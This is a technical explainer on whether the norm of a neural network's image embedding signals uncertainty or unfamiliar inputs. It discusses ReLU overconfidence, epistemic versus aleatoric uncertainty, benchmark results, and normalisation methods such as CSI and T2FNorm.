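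The entropy of a tie between two classes is a smaller fraction of the maximum when there are more classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the maximum entropy is 6.9 nats, while an image whose predicted probability is split evenly between two dog breeds has an entropy of 0.693 nats. An embedding must produce nearly equal logits for all 1,000 classes to approach the maximum.

A long embedding can also have near-maximal entropy in a large space. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, and the differences between 1,000 class weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions. Moving an embedding along any of the other 1,049 or more dimensions changes its norm without changing the class probabilities. An unfamiliar image that activates features the classifier doesn't use could therefore have a large norm and near-maximal entropy, in which case entropy would indicate uncertainty but the norm would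 not.

Direction also affects entropy when the norm stays the same. Suppose the weight vectors all have length one and point as far apart as possible, and an embedding makes equal angles with all classes except its best match. The gap between its top logit and every other logit is then

r cos θ · K/(K − 1),

where θ is the angle to the best-matching class. Halving the norm and halving the cosine have exactly the same effect on the probabilities. Pearce and colleagues measured both quantities in ResNet-18s and found that both tend to be lower for unfamiliar images. Entropy can therefore combine two signals, of which the norm is only one.

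When the class weight vectors are unevenly spaced, turning an embedding away from the most probable class can raise confidence. Pearce and colleagues give an example with weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The embedding (1, 0) points in the same direction as the third class's weight vector and gives that class a probability of 66.5%. The embedding (0.9, −0.44) has almost the same norm and a cosine of only 0.9 with the third class, but gives it 70% because it also points further away from the first class.

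The same team tested how much this arrangement matters. They fixed the last-layer weights of a small network in various positions, trained the other layers on three kinds of handwritten digit, and used pictures of clothes as unfamiliar inputs. Every version classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only the version with evenly spread weights and one with freely trained weights detected the clothes well. The fixed weights also affected the embeddings the other layers learned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the angles, but it does show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful entropy.

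Kirchhof and colleagues don't show how much of entropy's success comes from the norm, because they computed entropy and norm in different models. A more direct test would be to compute entropy in one classifier before and after scaling all its embeddings to the same length.

Training experiments suggest that the norm adds some information to the class scores. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) introduced a loss that raises the class entropy of unknown training examples, and a second loss that also lowers their norms and keeps the norms of known examples above a minimum. In a ResNet-18, a version that used both the norm and the class scores did best at very low false-alarm rates. In a smaller network, the entropy loss alone did as well or better with some random starting weights.

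### Scaling an input up without limit

The main objection comes from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which proves that for almost any input x, a ReLU network's confidence in some class on the scaled input αx approaches 100% as α grows.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Inside each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because there are finitely many regions and a straight line can't return to a convex region after leaving it, an input moving straight outwards from the origin must eventually stay in one region.

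From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1 regardless of the constant terms, including all the biases. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear functions within a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network.

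This corresponds to increasing r in the entropy formula instead of decreasing it. With the four feature detectors from the earlier example, a heron whose crest slightly resembles a floppy ear might have the embedding (1, 0.2, 0, 1). If the classifier's weights are (1, 1, −1, 1) for dog and (1, −1, 1, 1) for cat, the logits are 2.2 and 1.8, so the probability of dog is 60%. In a network without biases, multiplying every pixel value by ten also multiplies the embedding by ten, which raises the probability of dog to 98%.

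Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing all logits by a constant only means the input has to be larger before the network becomes equally confident.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of these examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly zero and the probabilities nearly uniform. They prove a bound on how far away an input must be for the probabilities to become nearly uniform, and call a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

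### Unfamiliar photographs are a different case

Short embeddings for unfamiliar photographs don't contradict the theorem. The theorem concerns a single input moved outwards along a straight line, which strengthens the features it already has. An unfamiliar photograph usually contains different features, at ordinary pixel values. For example, the unfamiliar images in the CIFAR swap by Draganov and colleagues were not brighter copies of the familiar ones. Hein and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

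They also measured how confident ordinary classifiers were on natural images. The figures are the average of the largest class probability.

| Trained on | New familiar images | Unfamiliar natural images | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 |

Confidence was lower for unfamiliar images in every case, as the small-norm account predicts, but the predictions were far from uniform, which for CIFAR-10 would mean a confidence of 0.1. If every image had the average confidence and all the losing classes tied, the CIFAR-10 network's top logit would lead by 5.1 for familiar images and by 3.4 for CIFAR-100 images. That is only a third less, so calling the unfamiliar embeddings "near the origin" is an exaggeration. They are closer to the origin than familiar embeddings,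 but still far from the flat top of the entropy curve.

The limited range of pixel values does not reliably prevent high confidence on meaningless images. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled each one up until the network was 99.9% confident. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1. They then reset every value above 1 to 1, which made each result a valid, mostly very bright image. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. If the network's biases are small, these images must have fairly long embeddings, since the bound above allows 95% confidence among ten classes only when rD is at least 5.1.

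A directed search found failures even more easily. Starting from noise images, the team changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. Average confidence reached 1.000 for all four datasets they trained on, although the images still looked like noise.

They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on worst-case alterations of that noise. For CIFAR-10, this raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3 and cut the share of highly confident predictions after resetting from 99.9% to 3.4%. The theorem still holds for such a network, but its effect appears farther out. The training did not reduce average confidence on CIFAR-100 images, which stayed at 0.764.

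Pearce and colleagues reply that scaling up an input is a misleading way to represent unfamiliarity. With only two input coordinates, moving outwards is the most obvious way to create an outlier, and the network has no complex features to extract. For images, they ask whether a digit with magnified pixel intensities should count as unfamiliar at all.

To test a wider range of inputs, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then sampled about 100 million patterns at random. The patterns that the network classified most confidently all had features resembling digits. This is reassuring about random inputs, but the sample covered only a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns, so it can't rule out the kind of confident noise that Hein and colleagues found by searching for it.

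Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute to entropy's failures on benchmark images. They trained ResNet-18s on each of five datasets (digits, clothes, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), treating the other four as unfamiliar. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, while a score based on the density of familiar embeddings in each part of the space reached 0.926. They attribute this 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar embeddings in overconfident regions, combined with familiar images that are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score of 1, to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have the same embedding and no score computed from it can separate them.

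This suggests that runaway confidence causes less than half of the failures on such datasets. The split is uncertain because it assumes an accurate density estimate. If the estimate missed some separable images, part of the 7.4 points is due to other causes, possibly including overconfidence.

### Ensembles, densities and LayerNorm

Combining several networks changes the limit but doesn't make it uniform. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, several uncertainty scores computed from multiple ReLU classifiers also settle at fixed values far from the data. In an ensemble of ten, for example, each network assigns almost all its probability to one class as the input grows. If eight predict dog and two predict cat, the average prediction settles at 80% dog.

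Bayesian methods rely on a similar kind of disagreement by treating a network's weights as random. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) varies the weights only in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, then checks whether predictions for a new input vary. For a linear classifier, changing a weight vector by δ changes its logit for an embedding z by δ · z, which grows in proportion to the norm of z. The disagreement can therefore grow as fast as the logits and keep the average confidence below 100%. In Miani's view, larger models and datasets reduce miscalibrated confidence but don't remove its structural cause.

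Density scores have the opposite limit from softmax confidence as an input is scaled up. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, uses a theorem about networks that estimate how common an embedding is among the training embeddings. Like Hein and colleagues' proof, the theorem's proof starts from the fact that a scaled-up input eventually stays in one linear region. There the embedding goes to infinity, where the density must approach zero under mild conditions, so the input ends up with almost no supporting evidence. The overbright heron would be rejected on its density score because its embedding is huge, but it would count as familiar by both its norm and its class entropy.

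If a LayerNorm produces the embedding, the norm stays below a fixed maximum however large the input grows, so the logits are bounded and confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) states the general conclusion in its title. The bound may still be too loose to help. LayerNorm gives a vector of 2,048 numbers a length of about 45 before learned scaling, which, with weight vectors of length one, still allows confidence that rounds to 100%.

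## Does the norm measure epistemic uncertainty?

The embedding norm probably reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, since even familiar images tend to have short embeddings when people find them ambiguous. The argument that it measures only epistemic uncertainty rests mainly on the URL benchmark, where the methods that best detected unfamiliar datasets were not the ones that best predicted errors within them. Researchers have tested class entropy and feature density in an experiment that separates the two kinds of uncertainty, but apparently not the norm.

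### Predicting errors within new datasets

URL's main test uses a dataset that the model did not train on. An image's embedding counts as correct if the image with the most similar embedding has the same class label. Recall@1 is the share of embeddings that are correct. R-AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect embedding has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one.

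Suppose three bird photographs have correct embeddings and a fourth has an incorrect one. If the fourth is more uncertain than two of the others, the R-AUROC is 0.67. A model that gives every unfamiliar image the same high uncertainty gets only 0.5, even if it perfectly separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Kirchhof and colleagues averaged the R-AUROC over datasets of birds, cars and shop products. MCInfoNCE, a version of InfoNCE that learns an uncertainty for each embedding, scored highest at 0.569, followed by loss prediction at 0.568. For comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with labels on the target classes reached 0.68, using its class entropy as the score. The InfoNCE norm and the class entropy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier did poorly, although both had done well at detecting unfamiliar datasets. SNGP was one of the few methods that did well at both tasks.

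The team concluded that the norm and class entropy measure epistemic uncertainty, while loss prediction and methods like MCInfoNCE measure aleatoric uncertainty. They reasoned that ranking images within an unfamiliar dataset depends more on how ambiguous each image is.

Human labels support this view of the R-AUROC. On five further datasets in which several people had labelled each image, the team measured how well each model's uncertainty matched the labellers' disagreement. Models with a higher R-AUROC tended to match it better, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They were also more likely to give a cropped image a higher uncertainty than the original.

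The paper's list of methods defines the InfoNCE uncertainty as the norm itself, not its inverse. Using the norm itself would reverse the ranking behind the norm's poor result. The definition is probably shorthand, because the out-of-distribution AUROC of 0.73 only makes sense with the inverse.

### When familiar and unfamiliar images are mixed

Many applications receive both kinds of image, so Kirchhof and colleagues also computed the R-AUROC on equal mixtures of ImageNet and each new dataset. HET-XL and SNGP did well. The other methods ranked mostly as they had in the detection test rather than in the main benchmark.

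Models make more errors on unfamiliar data, so knowing which dataset an image comes from already helps to predict errors. Suppose 20% of embeddings are wrong on ImageNet and 50% on the new dataset. A score that identifies the dataset perfectly, but can't rank images within either one, would have an R-AUROC of 0.66 on the mixture and 0.5 on the new dataset alone.

A user who expects a mixture could therefore use the norm to predict errors even if it contains no information about ambiguity. The norm would no longer be useful for this if all the images came from the new dataset.

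### Why the inference is indirect

The R-AUROC doesn't isolate aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on both an image's ambiguity and its distance from the original training data. Some bird species in the new dataset resemble ImageNet's birds much more than others do. If the model confuses two species because it never learned the markings that distinguish them, the error is epistemic, and a good epistemic score should help predict it.

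Some evidence suggests that lack of training data caused only a minority of the errors. The best pretrained ResNet-50 had an average Recall@1 of 0.48, and one trained on the target classes had 0.54, so most errors remained. But the extra training set was only half of each test set, and a larger one might have removed more errors.

The scores were also all fairly close to chance, with the best at 0.569. A method that scored 0.5 would be worse, but the gap would be too small to show that it measures a different kind of uncertainty.

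The norm could also track ambiguity in familiar images but not in new ones. Most models in the benchmark had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, but a model's score on ImageNet hardly predicted its score on the new datasets (rank correlation 0.09). Poor performance on unfamiliar birds is therefore weak evidence about what the norm measures on familiar images.

### Short embeddings for ambiguous familiar images

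Draganov and colleagues tested the norm on familiar data, using SimCLR and SimSiam encoders trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. They grouped each dataset's images into 20 ranges of norm and measured the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier in each range. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm for both methods and all three datasets.

They then compared norms with human judgements. For CIFAR training images, they used labels that combine several annotators' answers, and found that these labels were more often correct for images with larger norms. For the CIFAR-10 test images, they used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human answers per image, and measured disagreement by the entropy of those answers. The entropy is zero if everyone answers "frog", and 1 bit if half answer "cat" and half "dog". Images with larger norms had lower entropy.

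People's disagreement about a blurred animal looks like aleatoric uncertainty, since training the encoder on more photographs wouldn't make them agree. But an image that confuses people may also be unusual. A cat photographed from above, half hidden by a chair, is both hard to recognise and rare in the training data. The encoder might give it a short embedding for either reason.

The figures are also averages over groups of images. Such averages can change steadily even when the norm is a poor predictor for individual images, so they don't show how well the norm would rank an ambiguous photograph against a clear one.

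Examples from other models suggest that visibility matters. In their 2022 paper on image retrieval, Kirchhof and colleagues looked at the car photographs with the smallest and largest norms. In many of the small-norm photographs, cropping had removed characteristic parts of the car, something covered it, or there were several distracting objects. In the large-norm photographs, the lighting and camera angle made the car easy to identify. The same differences appeared within individual classes, so distinctive car designs can't be the only reason for the large norms.

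That model's loss used the norm as a measure of certainty, so the result doesn't show what happens when the loss ignores the norm. Scott and colleagues give an example from a digit classifier trained with cosine similarity, which does ignore it. The test digits with the smallest norms were noisier or more unusual than those with the largest. Again, "noisy" suggests ambiguity and "unusual" suggests unfamiliarity.

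### How ambiguity could shorten an embedding

Scott and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous image resembles training images with several labels, and that each label pulls its embedding in a different direction. If these pulls roughly cancel, the embedding ends up near the origin.

This explanation can't be quite right for an embedding that moves freely under a cosine-based loss. Each pull is perpendicular to the embedding, so none points towards the origin. Opposite pulls in the same step would cancel, and opposite pulls in successive steps would each lengthen the embedding slightly. The explanation could still work through shared weights, or through weight decay shrinking embeddings that receive no consistent updates.

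In a second explanation, which Kirchhof and colleagues take from earlier work, an embedding is the sum of vectors contributed by the visible features. Features of the same class contribute vectors that point the same way. Suppose a cat feature contributes (3, 0) and a dog feature contributes (0, 3). Two cat features give (6, 0), with a norm of 6. One of each gives (3, 3), with a norm of about 4.2. One cat feature alone, with the rest of the animal hidden, gives a norm of 3.

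On this account, hidden features and conflicting features both shorten the embedding, even if the network has seen thousands of similar images. Hidden features should shorten it more reliably, because an image with many conflicting features can still have a long embedding.

### The norm as the concentration of a distribution

Both teams turned this idea into a probabilistic model. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere. It has a central direction μ and a concentration κ, and its density at a point x on the sphere is

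p(x) = C(κ) exp(κ μ · x),

where C(κ) makes the total probability 1. If κ is zero, every direction is equally likely. As κ grows, the distribution gathers around μ.

An unnormalised embedding z can supply both parameters, with its direction as μ and its norm as κ. The exponent κ μ · x is then z · x. The longer the embedding, the narrower the range of locations it represents on the sphere.

If the norm is read as κ, the same norm implies very different amounts of spread in different dimensions. With κ = 5, the average cosine between a random draw and the centre is 0.80 in three dimensions but about 0.01 in 512. The scale of the norms is also arbitrary in an encoder trained on cosine similarity, so users can't treat its raw norms as values of κ. At most, the norms could have the same order as the true concentrations.

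Scott and colleagues trained a classifier whose loss treats the norm as κ. On car photographs, its least certain images showed cars far from the camera or at awkward angles. They tested how well its norm separated correct answers from mistakes, as they had for the cosine classifier:

| Dataset | AUROC, norm ignored in training | AUROC, norm used as concentration |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
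| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Giving the norm an explicit probabilistic meaning made it better at predicting mistakes on the two simpler datasets but worse on the CIFAR datasets. So the von Mises–Fisher model is a reasonable way to interpret the norm, but these results don't show that the model describes what the norm naturally measures.

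The spread of such a distribution usually represents aleatoric uncertainty. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes it as a sign that the input itself is "blurred, occluded, or polysemous". Epistemic uncertainty requires a different kind of spread. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as the total variance of an input's embedding across all network weights that are plausible given the training data.

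For unnormalised embeddings, this definition can contradict the usual claim that a small norm means high uncertainty. The total variance of the embeddings can't exceed their average squared norm, so if every plausible network places the heron near the origin, their embeddings of it can't differ by much, and its epistemic uncertainty would be low.

The norm fits the definition better if only the embedding's direction matters. Suppose two plausible networks differ by a sideways shift of length 1. This shift turns the spaniel's embedding (norm 7.0) by about 8° and the heron's (norm 1.4) by about 36°, so the heron's direction is much less certain. But weak activations may also make the shift smaller. If the networks differ only in the weights of a final linear layer without biases, halving the activations halves both the norm and the shift, and the angle stays the same. A short embedding therefore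 has a less certain direction only if the shift shrinks proportionally less than the norm.

### More data or more training?

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch et al., 2021) gives a more practical definition. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for an input unlike anything in the training set, and should fall once the model has learned from that input in training. If a small norm indicates epistemic uncertainty, training on herons should therefore increase the norm of their embeddings.

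The available evidence fits this prediction. In the CIFAR swap, images had larger norms when the network was trained on their own dataset, though that experiment replaced the training data instead of adding to it. In the simulation by Draganov and colleagues, more frequent classes developed larger norms.

Norms can change even when the data stay the same. For example, SimCLR's norms grew during training without weight decay and fell with a suitable amount of it. A raw norm therefore can't measure how much the network still has to learn. Dividing it by the average norm of a fixed set of familiar images would remove changes that affect all embeddings equally.

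Even a relative norm might depend more on repetition than on information. Suppose one class has 4,000 different photographs and another has 1,000 photographs that each appear four times. Both classes receive the same number of updates, but the first contains more information. If the two classes ended up with equal norms, the norm would be tracking the number of updates. Larger norms for the first class on new photographs would support the epistemic reading.

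Mukhoti and colleagues ran a similar test for other scores by training networks on increasingly large subsets of one digit dataset. As the subsets grew, the density of the training data around each embedding rose while class entropy stayed roughly the same, as expected if density measures epistemic uncertainty and entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. The test would be easy to repeat with relative norms.

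### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothes

The most direct way to separate the two readings is to compare clear pictures of new things with ambiguous pictures of familiar things. The ambiguous pictures should include some with missing evidence, such as a blurred 4, and some with conflicting evidence, such as a digit halfway between 4 and 9. The training set should contain similar pictures, or they would be unfamiliar as well. The possible readings then predict different norms:

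| What the norm measures | Blurred familiar digit | Digit between 4 and 9 | Clear picture of a shoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only epistemic uncertainty | Large | Large | Small |
| Only aleatoric uncertainty | Small | Small | Large |
| Amount of recognised features | Small | Possibly large | Small |

The last row follows from the feature-detector account. A digit between 4 and 9 can activate detectors for both, while a blurred digit and a shoe activate few detectors strongly. The closest existing evidence is from Dietterich and Guyer, who found that blurring familiar objects made their largest logits almost indistinguishable from those of novel objects. This fits the last row, but they measured logits instead of norms, and the training set didn't contain the blurred images.

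Mukhoti and colleagues created a suitable dataset, Dirty-MNIST, by combining ordinary handwritten digits with generated digits that have several plausible labels. They trained three networks on it and used pictures of clothes as the unfamiliar set. They compared class entropy with feature density, which they computed by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each class and adding up the densities. These are the AUROCs for separating digits from clothes:

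| Network | Class entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Class entropy was appropriately high for the ambiguous digits, but it was often similar for clothes. Feature density in the ResNet separated clothes from digits almost perfectly and was about the same for ambiguous and clear digits. In this network, entropy measured ambiguity among familiar inputs and density measured unfamiliarity.

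Density worked much worse in the other two networks because they mapped some images of clothes to the same places as digits, a problem called feature collapse. The ResNet's residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, help to prevent this by keeping different inputs apart. Its spectral normalisation also helps by limiting how much each layer can stretch distances.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can waste labels. In another experiment, a network's uncertainty scores repeatedly determined which digits people should label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting digits by density brought the network to 70% accuracy after 240 labels, but with class entropy accuracy peaked at 50%, because this method kept selecting ambiguous digits from which the network learned little. If ambiguous images also have short embeddings, selecting images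 by norm would waste labels in the same way.

Class entropy also doesn't reliably measure epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one network gives a heron a 100% probability of being a cat and another gives it a 100% probability of being a dog. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from disagreement. If both networks instead predicted 50% cat and 50% dog, the average would have the same entropy with no disagreement. Researchers often treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual networks as aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the entropy of an unfamiliar input could be low, high or anything in between in networks trained on the same data. So short embeddings don't give every unfamiliar input near-uniform class probabilities.

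Scores based on an embedding's position don't always measure epistemic uncertainty either. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores uncertainty by how typical an image's CLIP embedding is of its predicted class. In a small sample of ImageNet images, high uncertainty mostly reflected ambiguity, as in a picture of a Siamese cat, or noisy labels, as in a picture involving the classes "cowboy boot" and "cowboy hat". An unusual wooden spoon also received a high uncertainty score, although the model classified it correctly.

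### Do atypical features mean a different distribution?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection. Some detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, while others use class probabilities to measure how unsure the classifier is of the label. Neither kind tests whether the input comes from a different distribution, so both can get that wrong.

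An unfamiliar input can have features typical of the training data. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A dog that activates the network's cat features should also have a large embedding norm.

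A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. In the team's tests, scores based on class probabilities distinguished these photographs from images of classes outside ImageNet with AUROCs of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to epistemic uncertainty. Unlimited training data could remove all uncertainty about a model's weights, and therefore its epistemic uncertainty. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so detecting them must be a different task from measuring epistemic uncertainty. To illustrate this, they trained a linear classifier on the features of a fixed network and tracked the uncertainty in the classifier's weights. As the training set grew, this uncertainty shrank and became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

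This weakens the inference from the URL benchmark, which used detection of unfamiliar datasets as its test of epistemic uncertainty, because a score could pass that test without measuring uncertainty about the weights. But the argument about unlimited data is less convincing for a whole network than for a linear layer. Unlimited photographs of cats and dogs can determine every weight of a small linear classifier, but many different deep networks could give the same outputs for all cats and dogs and different outputs for herons, so epistemic uncertainty about herons would remain.

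### Replies in defence of the norm

Defenders can point out that much of the objection concerns classifiers. A network that only has to separate cats from trucks doesn't need to learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Contrastive training requires an encoder to distinguish each training image from thousands of others, which encourages it to learn more varied features. This should reduce the overlap but can't remove it, because the training still doesn't encourage the encoder to learn features that are the same in all its training images.

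Larger models trained on more data also learn more varied features, but Li and colleagues found that this improves detection only slowly. To estimate the best result any score could achieve, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC for detecting images from classes outside ImageNet stayed just below 0.95.

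That estimate isn't a strict limit for the norm, because a linear classifier can't generally compute the norm. Suppose familiar embeddings lie on a circle of radius 5 around the origin and unfamiliar ones on a circle of radius 1. The norm separates them perfectly, while any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. This argument is strongest for vision transformers. A ResNet's average-pooled coordinates are never negative, so their sum, a linear score, often ranks inputs similarly to the norm.

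Li and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance includes many irrelevant directions. Keeping only the most useful ones raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions differed from one unfamiliar dataset to another. Using the norm doesn't require choosing directions, but it gives every coordinate the same weight, so irrelevant features can still lengthen an embedding.

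The most defensible reply is the narrower claim that the norm measures how strongly an input activates features the network has learned. A small norm would then be a reason to distrust an embedding, whether the cause is a new object or a bad photograph. This could be more useful than detecting every change of distribution. If a hospital's new scanner changes the distribution of images but the network still classifies them correctly, the doctors need no warning. But when a doctor does get a warning, a small norm alone can't show whether to take a clearer image or stop relying on the network for that kind of case.

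## What does normalisation discard, and how can the signal be kept or replaced?

Scaling an embedding to length one removes its norm, and no later calculation on the result can recover it. If two photographs have the embeddings (12, 16) and (3, 4), with norms of 20 and 5, both become (0.6, 0.8) after normalisation. Any score computed from that point alone is the same for both photographs, even if one clearly shows a spaniel and the other shows an unfamiliar heron.

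How much information normalisation discards depends on the encoder. If unfamiliar images reliably have shorter embeddings, normalisation removes a useful signal. DINOv2's final LayerNorm already makes the norms almost equal, so normalising its embeddings discards little. An embedding's direction can also carry information about unfamiliarity, which is why several scores that ignore the norm still work well.

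### Which vector loses its norm

SimCLR normalises only the projection head's output, so the encoder's output, which most people use after training, keeps its norm. This norm may rank images differently from the norm of the head's output before normalisation, because the head stretches some directions more than others. CLIP has no head to discard after training and computes similarity from the encoder's normalised final output, so a user who wants the norm has to take the vector from just before normalisation.

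A search index or an embedding service may supply only vectors of length one. To recover the original norms, the user then has to run the images through the encoder again, which requires access to both.

The simplest way to keep the signal is to store the norm as one extra number beside the direction. Multiplying the two gives back the original embedding. For an embedding of 768 numbers at 32-bit precision, the norm adds 4 bytes to 3,072, or about 0.13%. Cosine search works as before, and the norm can serve as a separate warning of uncertainty.

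### Multiplying the norm by a similarity

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, put the norm and the direction into one score. They found two properties of SimCLR embeddings "surprisingly effective" for detecting unfamiliar images: the cosine similarity to the nearest training image, and the norm. Their basic score is the product

s(x) = maxₘ cos(z(x), z(xₘ)) · ||z(x)||,

where xₘ runs over the training images and z is the output of the projection head. A low score indicates an unfamiliar image.

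Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its nearest training image. The two photographs above then score 18 and 4.5. A third photograph with a norm of 20, whose nearest training image has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it, scores 10.

When a score multiplies the embedding norm by the cosine, the factor that varies more in percentage terms has more influence on the ranking. If the norms vary by 2% and the cosines by 20%, the norm hardly matters. Multiplying by the norm can also make the ranking worse. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar set for CLIP, unfamiliar images tend to have larger norms, so the multiplication would make them look more familiar.

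The full CSI method also changes the training. Tack and colleagues treat strongly altered copies of an image, such as rotated ones, as negatives instead of positives, and train a small classifier to recognise which alteration they applied. At test time they apply the same alterations to the new image, divide each alteration's score by the average embedding norm of the training images under that alteration, and add up the results. The division prevents an alteration that produces long embeddings from dominating the sum.

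They tested this by training on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treating the other nine as unfamiliar. The average AUROC over the ten classes was 0.943, against 0.901 for the best earlier method. With broader groups of CIFAR-100 classes, it was 0.896, against 0.798. These comparisons show that the whole method works, but isolating the norm's contribution would require scoring the same encoder with the cosine alone.

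Tack and colleagues suggest that contrastive training lengthens familiar embeddings because this is an easy way to make two copies of an image more similar. Shifting both embeddings outwards by the same vector can raise their cosine similarity. For example, adding (10, 10) to (3, 4) and (4, 3) gives (13, 14) and (14, 13), and raises their cosine from 0.96 to 0.997. Multiplying both embeddings by the same number would leave the cosine unchanged.

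Le-Gia and Ahn (2023), in *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a more general version. They assume that the embeddings of an image's altered copies follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean lies at a distance μ from the origin. If the spread stays fixed, the expected cosine between two copies increases with μ. It can't exceed

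(Φ(μ/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ))²,

where σ is the standard deviation along the direction of the mean and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is 0.47 when μ equals σ and 0.91 when μ is twice σ, so copies can agree closely only if their mean is far from the origin compared with their spread.

A network could also meet this condition by reducing the spread, so the theorem doesn't show that training must lengthen embeddings. In the training run that Le-Gia and Ahn plot, the norms of familiar and unfamiliar images both rose quickly for a few epochs and then gradually fell. The familiar images ended with the larger norms because theirs fell less.

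### Training the norm on outliers

Le-Gia and Ahn also propose a method, OECL, that trains the difference in norm directly. It adds images that stand in for unfamiliar data, called outliers, to SimCLR-style training and uses the norm to separate them from the familiar images. The outliers can be taken from a large collection of random pictures or be heavily distorted versions of the familiar images.

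Random pictures are useful as examples of unfamiliar data where distortions fail. CSI's rotations, for instance, are poor examples for aerial or microscope images, which look just as normal when rotated. But Le-Gia and Ahn found that outliers too far from the familiar images could make detection worse. An encoder trained to give holiday photos short embeddings might still give a long one to a tissue sample with an unknown disease.

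Training can make the norm represent something other than familiarity. Le-Gia and Ahn cite MagFace, a face-recognition method that uses the norm to represent image quality. A blurred photograph of a person should then have a short embedding even if that person appears often in the training data.

### Normalising only during training

A classifier can train on normalised embeddings and still use the norm afterwards. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) normalises the embeddings during training, then computes the detection score from the unnormalised ones, so the logits depend on the norm again at test time. A longer embedding can't lower the training loss, so the network has to separate the classes by direction.

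The energy score, a common detector, illustrates the effect. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. With the weight vectors (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, the embedding (12, 16) scores 16.0 and (3, 4) scores 4.3. If the user also normalised at test time, both would score 1.4.

*T2FNorm* (2023), a preprint of the same work, compares the embedding norms of familiar CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar house numbers in a ResNet-18. The two sets of norms overlapped less when the network was trained with normalisation than with ordinary training. Scott and colleagues' cosine classifiers also had more informative norms than their ordinary classifiers. So normalising during training need not weaken the signal, and may strengthen it, as long as the user keeps the raw embedding at test time.

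The preprint found a similar reduction in overlap for LogitNorm, which normalises the logits instead of the embedding. If f is the vector of logits and y is the correct class, its loss is

L = −log ( exp(f_y / (τ||f||)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ / (τ||f||)) ).

Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so the classifier can't lower it just by scaling them up.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* measured the norms of logits and embeddings in several ResNets and found them roughly proportional. This relationship doesn't hold for every possible embedding, because some directions in embedding space don't affect the logits.

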